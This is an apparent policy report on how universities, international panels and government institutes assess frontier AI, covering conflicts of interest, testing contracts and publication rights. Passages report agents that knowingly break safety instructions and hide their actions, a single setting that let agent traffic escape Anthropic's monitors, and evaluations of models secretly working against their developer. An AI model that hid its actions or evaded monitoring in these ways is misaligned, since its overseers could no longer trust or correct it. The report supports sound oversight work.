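The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. The government chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to chair the report. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its contents. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

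The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel writes annual reports and shorter briefs on the non-military uses of AI, but may not prescribe policies. UN staff provide support, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. The scientists therefore have more control over their findings than those on the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

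The UN panel published its first brief, about the attack on Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026, more than two weeks before the EU panel's special meeting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the argument. Losing control of an AI system requires a goal that its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in the attack. One lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one was that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

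Neither body can require a developer to hand over documents or models. They can interpret only what companies, governments and other researchers make available, so their reviews will not cover a risk that a developer has noticed but kept quiet about. No one is obliged to respond to them either, whereas the EU panel can force the AI Office to consider an alert. However, the two reviewing bodies have more control over what they publish. The Commission's secretariat can withhold an opinion of the EU panel if it would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's "strategic interests".

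The three groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. If all three reach the same conclusion, that does not amount to three independent opinions.

### Experts with ties to industry

Strict rules on conflicts of interest could exclude the people who know most about frontier models. Zenner points out that the best AI researchers often have ties to industry through research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work. He would accept this as long as enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. Somebody who has tested an unreleased model knows what developers measure and which of their claims to question, and so may have a better idea of what to ask for than a professor who has only used the public version.

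Relaxing the rules risks capture, in which an assessor's questions or findings gradually shift towards the interests of those it assesses. A panel member who hopes for more work from a developer, like the evaluator in Bak-Coleman's example, might delay supporting an alert.

The appointments suggest that the Commission took a view close to Zenner's. Gleave has a seat although FAR.AI works for developers. The Commission may have imposed restrictions on him, or decided that a contract with his organisation does not compromise him personally. The rules have not excluded everyone with experience inside the companies, though nobody knows how many well-informed people decided not to apply.

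A balanced panel gives some protection against conflicts of interest when 60 people vote, but much less when three people read a developer's confidential documents and tell the other members what those members are allowed to know. It would make sense to accept some industry ties among ordinary members and almost none among the rapporteur and contributors on a case. The regulation allows this, because the Commission must consider conflicts of interest each time it assigns a task.

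Keeping members with conflicts of interest out of a vote can make it harder for the panel to issue an alert. The regulation requires a majority of the panel's members, which, read literally, includes those who don't vote. If ten of the 60 members had to sit out a decision about a developer they had worked with, an alert would need 31 votes from the remaining 50, or 62 per cent. The effect would be greatest for the developers with the most ties to the panel. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce the problem by counting only members who are free to vote, if the regulation allows it.

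The ban on working for a provider lasts only as long as a member's term. A member could join a developer soon after leaving the panel, much as Klyman joined Google after scoring it for the transparency index. A waiting period would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it might deter younger researchers, who are more likely to need a job when their two-year term ends. Zenner particularly wanted younger researchers on the panel.

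## Universities in government AI institutes: consortia, grants and testing

The EU's Scientific Panel has no laboratory, so its members mostly judge what others have found. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government institute whose staff test frontier models. Both institutes also work with universities, which can join a consortium, apply for a grant or take part in a joint study. Much of this work improves testing methods, while officials test unreleased models without the universities.

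### The consortium around the US institute

President Biden ordered NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, and in November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium to help develop guidelines and standards. It had more than 200 members at its launch in February 2024, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, according to Government Technology. The founding list (NIST, 2024) also includes Amazon, Anthropic and American University's business school. Developers therefore belonged to the same body as academics who might assess them. That is reasonable for writing standards, which requires people who know how the models work, but it would be an odd way to organise an audit.

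Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain that only organisations can join and that the agreement must name everyone who takes part, even informally. A professor who wants help from a new doctoral student has to wait for a signed amendment. Members are expected to bring expertise, data, models, products or meeting space. In return they can influence how people measure AI systems, but they get no frontier model to test. Under the current agreement, NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium.

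It is hard to identify anything the consortium itself produced. In a March update, NIST (2026) lists draft guidelines on automated evaluations, publications on statistics and on monitoring models after release, and outlines of two draft standards. NIST credits none of these to the consortium, although members may have contributed. According to the FAQs from July 2026, the consortium's activities were expected to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that little had been happening.

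The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST turned it into the NIST AI Consortium and added the promotion of American AI technology to its aims. It now has six task groups. One works on evaluation methods, and NIST is restarting another on chemical and biological security. Three others write draft standards, design templates for documenting AI systems, and develop tools for a NIST programme on AI's risks and impacts. The sixth studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models, to make the models usable for intelligence analysis.

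Existing members had to sign an amendment, which gives them a fixed three-sentence text about the consortium. The FAQs add that "any further public statements should not be made." Members may share NIST's own announcements, but they must send NIST the draft of any outside piece, such as an op-ed, for clearance. The FAQs do not say whether this includes journal articles or opinion pieces on other subjects. The neighbouring questions are about publicity, so the rule probably covers only writing about the consortium and would still let a professor publish her own tests of a model. However, she apparently could not publicly complain that the consortium was neglecting a risk.

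Universities joined the consortium in 2024 to work on AI safety, but NIST has since rewritten its stated purpose twice within five months. The second change came in October 2026. NIST now invites new members to help build a measurement science that will promote the development of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. It also warns that the consortium's activities may change with the government's priorities.

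### Grants from the British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside researchers to do their own work. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems, such as financial markets and healthcare, from AI-related risks. More than 300 universities, businesses and non-profits had applied, so fewer than 7 per cent succeeded. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, puts the programme's total budget at £8.5 million, with £4 million for this first phase.

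The Alignment Project is a larger programme that funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and stay under human control, with up to £1 million per project. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By the time UK AISI announced the first 60 awards, new partners and further funding had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per award. The government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, also offers computing resources, which many university laboratories lack.

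The project's funders include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, as well as public bodies and charities. A developer that pays into a common fund has less influence over any one laboratory than one that pays the laboratory directly, at least if the state decides who gets the grants. Raji and colleagues proposed a common fund for auditors for the same reason. The arrangement would still be awkward if a laboratory wanted to use its grant to show that Anthropic's safeguards don't work.

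Most alignment research is unlikely to lead to that conflict, because it concerns how to build safe systems, not whether a particular company has built one. It can still help assessors. Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany won a grant that pays for five people to work full time for two years on how models detect that they are being tested, the problem that worries Selsam at OpenAI. A customer account and a few hundred dollars of credits would not support such slow research.

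Researchers can choose a project within the subjects the institute has picked, but the government can change those subjects. When it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would no longer focus on bias or the spread of disinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported. A study like Buolamwini and Gebru's would now seem a poor fit. But the change was less complete than it sounded, since Granted AI lists AI-generated misinformation among the subjects of the smaller programme, and the institute later paid for a very large study of how well AI can change people's minds.

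### A joint study of persuasion

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to an AI model or a human, who tried to persuade them in two to ten turns, and the participant rated the position again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers subtracted the control group's change in agreement from that of the other groups to remove the effect of simply holding a conversation and answering the same question twice.

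The AI persuaders were commercial models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to rely on information. Most of the effort went into finding people who could beat them. The best amateurs came from an online tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

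| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points above control) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best amateurs from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. The figures for the debaters need care because the 4.6 pools three experiments, while the 4.1 comes from the second alone. In the first experiment, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

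Between the two experiments, the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims but were only one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. For one group of participants, the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and aim for about the same length. The models often missed the length target, so the researchers adjusted it every day. If an AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of conversations and the goal was 51, they would ask for 45 in the rest, since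 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more facts, or at least more claims that sound like facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants could hardly tell which partners were making false claims. Thirteen averages are a small sample. The slowed-down AI also wrote less, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of length. But random assignment makes it fairly convincing that the volume of text gave the AI its advantage.

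The fourth experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political views, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any measurable effect on a new donation. The researchers had preregistered the four experiments but not this follow-up.

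The setting also favored the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people, but here they had to type to strangers who were paid to take part, and they couldn't paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that human persuaders might do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them. The study is strong evidence that AI beats skilled humans at persuading strangers in typed conversations, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in an election campaign.

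### Who did what

Three of the study's eight authors belong to both Oxford and AISI, so the two institutions were not really separate parties. The three include Hackenburg, who designed the experiments, and Christopher Summerfield, who supervised them. Two other authors work only for AISI, one only for Oxford, one at Stanford and one at the London School of Economics. AISI funded the study, and one of its staff led the work on the software that matched participants with persuaders. An Oxford ethics committee and a review board at AISI both approved it.

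None of this seems to have required secret access, since the models were commercial products. The institute mainly contributed money and engineers. Few university departments could pay professional canvassers £140 an hour and then hold thousands of live conversations. The authors report no funding from a developer, so the study avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. However, Oxford's involvement does not provide an independent check on AISI.

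AISI also decided what other researchers may see. The data and code behind the results are public, but AISI's policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties, so only 24 example conversations are available. AISI has good reasons for this policy, since transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis, but they cannot recount the factual claims, which an automated system identified and checked, so the explanation for the AI's advantage is harder to verify than the advantage itself.

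### What a government can add

A government that tests models before release can offer developers things that a professor cannot. According to NIST's March 2026 update, CAISI's agreements with three developers gave it privileged access to models before and after release. The developers also waived their terms of service so that CAISI could jailbreak the models. Without such a waiver, a doctoral student who jailbreaks a model with a role-play prompt would be breaching the developer's terms of service.

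In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers on weapons with information that universities are not allowed to hold.

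CAISI also has agreements with Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois, which NIST lists separately from those with developers. These agreements give CAISI private benchmarks and proprietary data, and let it share benchmarks that it has improved. An academic could therefore write a test that CAISI runs on a model the academic never gets to see. This seems a sensible way to combine a university's expertise with a government's access, provided the academic learns the result.

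Access of this kind can produce useful findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. Neither institute can compel a developer to cooperate or to act on its findings. Both must negotiate access, as a university would, though they have more to bargain with.

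### What a government can take away

A government can quickly undo an arrangement of this kind, as the US did with its institute, CAISI, in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Testing continued, and the government still learned what the models could do, but the public and most academics did not.

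By November the institute had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. The claim rests on two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that politics will now affect the institute's findings or keep them from being made public, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it attention and money. The institute gets $10 million a year. AISI's budget is about eight times that by the Associated Press's count, and nearly six times by Transformer's.

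A change in government priorities can affect what academics study even when nobody suppresses a result. The administration's AI Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and to examine whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Chinese models are worth studying, but a professor who depends on CAISI for access would find it much easier to investigate censorship in DeepSeek than racial bias in an American model.

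One possible protection is to put the institute inside a university. In 2024 Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, so the university employs the testers. Canada chose a looser arrangement that year. Its institute is part of the government, but it funds academics' own projects through CIFAR, a research charity that selects the projects, and runs government-led projects separately. The Canadian institute and CIFAR both contribute to Britain's Alignment Project.

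A minister would find it harder to dismiss a professor in Singapore than the head of CAISI, and a charity that chooses grants on scientific merit can keep some independence from the government of the day. But the money in both cases still comes from the state, which could cut it. Being based at a university also doesn't give the institute a stronger claim to access unreleased models. If the government lost interest, the researchers might keep their posts and their right to publish, but they would have to go back to testing whatever developers were willing to show them.

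## Confidential testing before release and the right to publish

Developers sometimes show outsiders an unreleased model, but usually only after the outsiders have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A university can keep information confidential for a few weeks without much trouble, but it has more difficulty with a contract that lets the developer decide what its researchers may eventually publish.

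### Academic norms and developers' terms

Testing an unreleased model can conflict with several obligations of academic research. Journals and colleagues expect academics to describe their methods, share enough data and code for others to repeat the work, and reach their own conclusions. A doctoral student also has to put her results in a thesis, which her university normally makes public.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with testers. One lets testers use their results in academic publications if the use is non-commercial, they have permission to reveal any confidential information, and OpenAI approves in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models and all their outputs. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts set no deadline for its decision.

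Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the planned date of publication. A laboratory that tests a model in March and publishes in May, after the launch, is therefore freer to publish its results, provided that it tested the same version customers got. Safety testers often need a different version, and OpenAI gives some of them a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. If the company never releases that version, the results could stay confidential long after the launch. Under another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but two years is a long wait for a doctoral student. The terms of the contract are also confidential, so a laboratory might need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

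Non-profits have accepted such conditions. METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval for its post about the company's tests of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. For its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but a communications department mainly protects the company's reputation, and requiring its approval is hard to reconcile with authors' control of their conclusions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

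| | Usual academic practice | Terms for testing unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and data | Others can repeat the study | Outputs of OpenAI's unreleased models are confidential |
| Time | Researchers stop when they have enough evidence | SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra |
| Text | Authors consider reviewers' comments but control the conclusions | OpenAI's contract requires its written approval |
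| Theses | Examiners read the whole thesis and the university makes it public | OpenAI's published excerpts make no exception for theses |

An assessor can avoid these terms by testing only models that are already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations dated from March 2023 to September 2026, of which 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

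### Why universities refuse publication bans

Many universities will not sign a research contract that lets a sponsor forbid publication. They exist partly to produce public knowledge, and a ban could leave a student without a thesis or a young researcher without the papers she needs for her next job. Stanford's policy on openness in research, for example, allows a short delay for a sponsor's comments only if there is no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes.

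Export controls give American universities a further reason to protect their right to publish. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign student inside the United States can count as exporting it to her home country, which may require a licence. Fundamental research is exempt, meaning research that the researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A laboratory that lets a developer veto publication may lose the exemption for that project. It would then have to determine whether the technology is controlled and, if so, obtain licences or keep some foreign students off the project. Much AI research would still need no licence, but a study of the weapons information a model can provide might.

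The exemption applies only to what the research produces. Confidential source code that a developer gives the laboratory may still fall under the controls, even if the laboratory is free to publish its own findings.

Universities do let sponsors read papers before publication. Research contracts commonly give the sponsor 30 to 60 days to identify its own confidential information or an invention it wants to patent. The researchers remove the confidential information and may wait another month or two for a patent application. They can ignore any other comments and publish when the time is up. The research keeps its export-control exemption as long as the review serves only these purposes and the delay is temporary. OpenAI's published clause is much broader, because it covers the tester's own results and requires approval, with no time limit. A university's lawyers would probably try to change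 it.

A professor can sometimes avoid the problem by testing the model as a private consultant, because university publication rules mostly govern research done at the university. But she would normally have to work without her students and laboratory, and the university would not be the assessor.

### A two-week test in a university calendar

Suppose a developer offers an American laboratory two weeks with an unreleased model in March 2027. To see how much the model helps novices, the researchers want 60 volunteers with no training in biology to plan a harmless laboratory procedure, half of them with its help. Research on volunteers needs approval from an ethics committee, but a study in which the researchers write all the prompts themselves probably doesn't. The table compares the two studies, using invented but ordinary waiting times.

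| Date in 2027 | Developer | Study with volunteers | Study with prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Offers access | Researchers start planning | Researchers start planning |
| 22 February | | Ethics application goes in | University signs the contract |
| 1–12 March | Gives access | Cannot begin | Researchers test the model |
| 19 March | | | Developer receives the draft for a 60-day review |
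| 23 March | Releases the model | | |
| 5 April | | Committee approves the study | |
| 18 May | | | Review ends and the paper goes to a journal |
| 18 November | | | Journal publishes the paper after peer review |

The volunteer study finishes more than three weeks after the window closes. The researchers could run it on the released model without a contract, but the results would come too late to affect the release. The simpler study finishes on time, but the journal publishes it almost eight months after the launch. The researchers could post a preprint, a version not yet peer reviewed, on 18 May. Even then, for the first eight weeks after launch, the public would have only the developer's account of the researchers' work in the system card, the testing report released with the model.

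Some of the delay is avoidable. An ethics committee can approve a general protocol before any model is available, and a university can negotiate a standard contract in advance. If both were in place by February, the volunteer study could at least start on 1 March. Peer review would still be slow, so researchers would have to publish any urgent warning in a preprint.

### Academics who have tested unreleased models

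OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. More than 50 took part, according to the system card, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the group leaned towards English-speaking Western countries and people with advanced degrees. One was Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester. The Financial Times reported in April 2023 that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and had connected the model to outside tools that found a place to make it. White could talk about this publicly after the model's release.

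These experts took part as individuals, and OpenAI noted in its card that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. Since then, specialist organisations have received most of the credit. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model before release, the company named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The list may not have been complete, because the questionnaire also let companies choose not to identify their testers.

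University teams occasionally help with testing before release. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic credits partners at Carnegie Mellon University with help on tests in which the model tries to break into a simulated computer network. The card does not specify what the university could publish. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had panels of subject experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Some of the experts may well have been academics, but they answered a survey that OpenAI had written rather than running their own study.

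No university team's terms for publishing results from pre-release tests of a 2026 frontier model appear to be public. The known terms for that year come from non-profits and companies, and the most detailed ones apply to evaluators who work inside the developers.

### The September pledges

Before 2026, outside testers mostly sent questions to a model over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two short experiments with closer access. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to notice this flaw. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating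 the attack on Hugging Face.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently. The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Charnock and colleagues. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised "employee-like access".

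On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 researchers published a letter the same day asking for evaluators with no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, so it does not seem to meet that condition.

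### The October dispute over publication

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. As late as 5 October, they said, both companies were still asking for strict editorial control, although Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control" and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

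Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had seen a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI's reply is compatible with such a contract, because a company that decides what is confidential can control much of a report without approving all of it.

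Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the second level they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The third level adds access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to those at the second. METR, which has six people at Anthropic, started at the third level. SecureBio started at the first, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

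A university laboratory with no previous relationship would presumably also start at the first level, which includes the approval clause that many universities refuse. It might have to accept that clause once to qualify for terms it could have signed from the beginning.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

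In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it had fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described publicly. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with that person.

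The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job over the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was actually fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

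OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with both a leak and ordinary caution. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators, who rely on them to learn how a company really works. Charnock and colleagues had already warned that staff might censor themselves when outsiders are present. The right to publish is less useful to assessors if employees will not talk to them.

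### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on the terms the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
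| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its priorities within that run; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

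Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from presenting a stray remark as a finding, but an employee's account of a missing safeguard may be hard to verify without OpenAI's confirmation.

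Critics objected that the assessors had much less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, added that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

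The critics seem right about the promise, since most employees use the company's messaging system. The arrangement is still an improvement on testing through a public interface. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models, depending on what their evaluation requires. But thezvi points out that none of the four firms is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was one of the main reasons for having people inside the company.

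Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named a university as an evaluator. OpenAI has named four evaluators, and Anthropic has named three others, Faculty, METR and SecureBio. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

### Secrets, hazards and suppression

Developers have good reasons to keep some of what evaluators see confidential. Charnock and colleagues distinguish written secrets, such as plans for future research, from the know-how an evaluator picks up by watching engineers solve problems. Redaction can't remove know-how from an evaluator's memory, so they suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival. American bank examiners in certain senior posts have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A waiting period for evaluators, like one for members of the EU's panel, would be hardest on younger researchers.

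The hardest information to handle is both commercially valuable and important for safety. Anthropic withholds model architecture, the basic design of a model, even from METR. Yet the researchers OpenAI dismissed said they had warned that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who cannot see the design cannot properly check that warning. She can still measure how well the model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, and report that the company withheld the design.

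Researchers who report dangerous findings need to keep the details secret. GPT-4's system card illustrated White's method with a leukaemia drug and noted that someone could apply it to dangerous compounds. This showed readers what the model could do without giving them a recipe for a dangerous compound, and other chemists could try the harmless version. A university could publish that kind of result without much embarrassment, but a developer that suppressed the whole finding would mainly be protecting itself.

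Findings can be suppressed even when the developer has no veto. METR and Redwood disclosed in their report on the Hugging Face attack that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. But they also acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Their openness is commendable, but the pressure resembles the one Bak-Coleman described, and giving evaluators full editorial control would not remove it.

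### Redactions, delays and tiered reports

Charnock and colleagues, including Casper and Reuel, recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact narrow categories of information agreed beforehand, and would publish a plan for dealing with the reports' recommendations. Most of the group's proposed rules have precedents in other industries, but few have been properly tested at an AI company.

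Agreed categories of confidential information help only if they are specific. "Commercially sensitive" could cover almost any embarrassing fact about a company trying to sell shares, while "source code" or "customer names" leaves less to argue about. The parties could also let an independent lawyer settle disputed passages, so that the developer would not judge its own confidentiality claims.

Readers should also know where a report leaves material out. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to say whether redactions matter to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a wider review of four developers, omitted some context without marking each cut. When a cut is marked, readers know which conclusion to treat cautiously and can ask the company why it made the cut. Evaluators can mark cuts only if their contract allows them to describe its terms.

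A delay works well for a flaw that the developer can fix. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to repair one of the monitoring gaps that METR found, so a 90-day wait like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed would have been ample. Universities are used to such delays from sponsor reviews, and many let students postpone the release of a thesis. However, the agreement must set an end date, or the delay becomes a ban. A delay is also of little use when the finding is a weapon recipe, which may be just as dangerous a year later.

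A tiered report has different versions for different readers. The developer would get everything, a government body might get a largely unredacted report in serious cases, and the public would get the findings without the dangerous details. A university could do something similar with a thesis by letting examiners read a confidential appendix. Other academics could not check the evidence in the appendix, but the student would still get her degree and the public could read her conclusions.

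Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings but would have to disclose that the assessment had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But universities already refuse publication bans, and this clause would be close to one. A student could lose years of work without being able to explain why. Anthropic's second level of access looks much more acceptable, since evaluators at that level can publish without approval and dispute redactions openly. With a fixed review period and a written list of what the company may redact, it would resemble an ordinary sponsored research contract.

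## Audit laws and whether a university can be the auditor

A contract with good publication terms would let a university study an unreleased model, but it would not make the university an auditor. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and other states are preparing to approve or register auditors. Neither Illinois nor California reserves this work for commercial firms, but a university may still struggle to meet the demands of an audit and the rules on independence.

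### How an audit differs from a study

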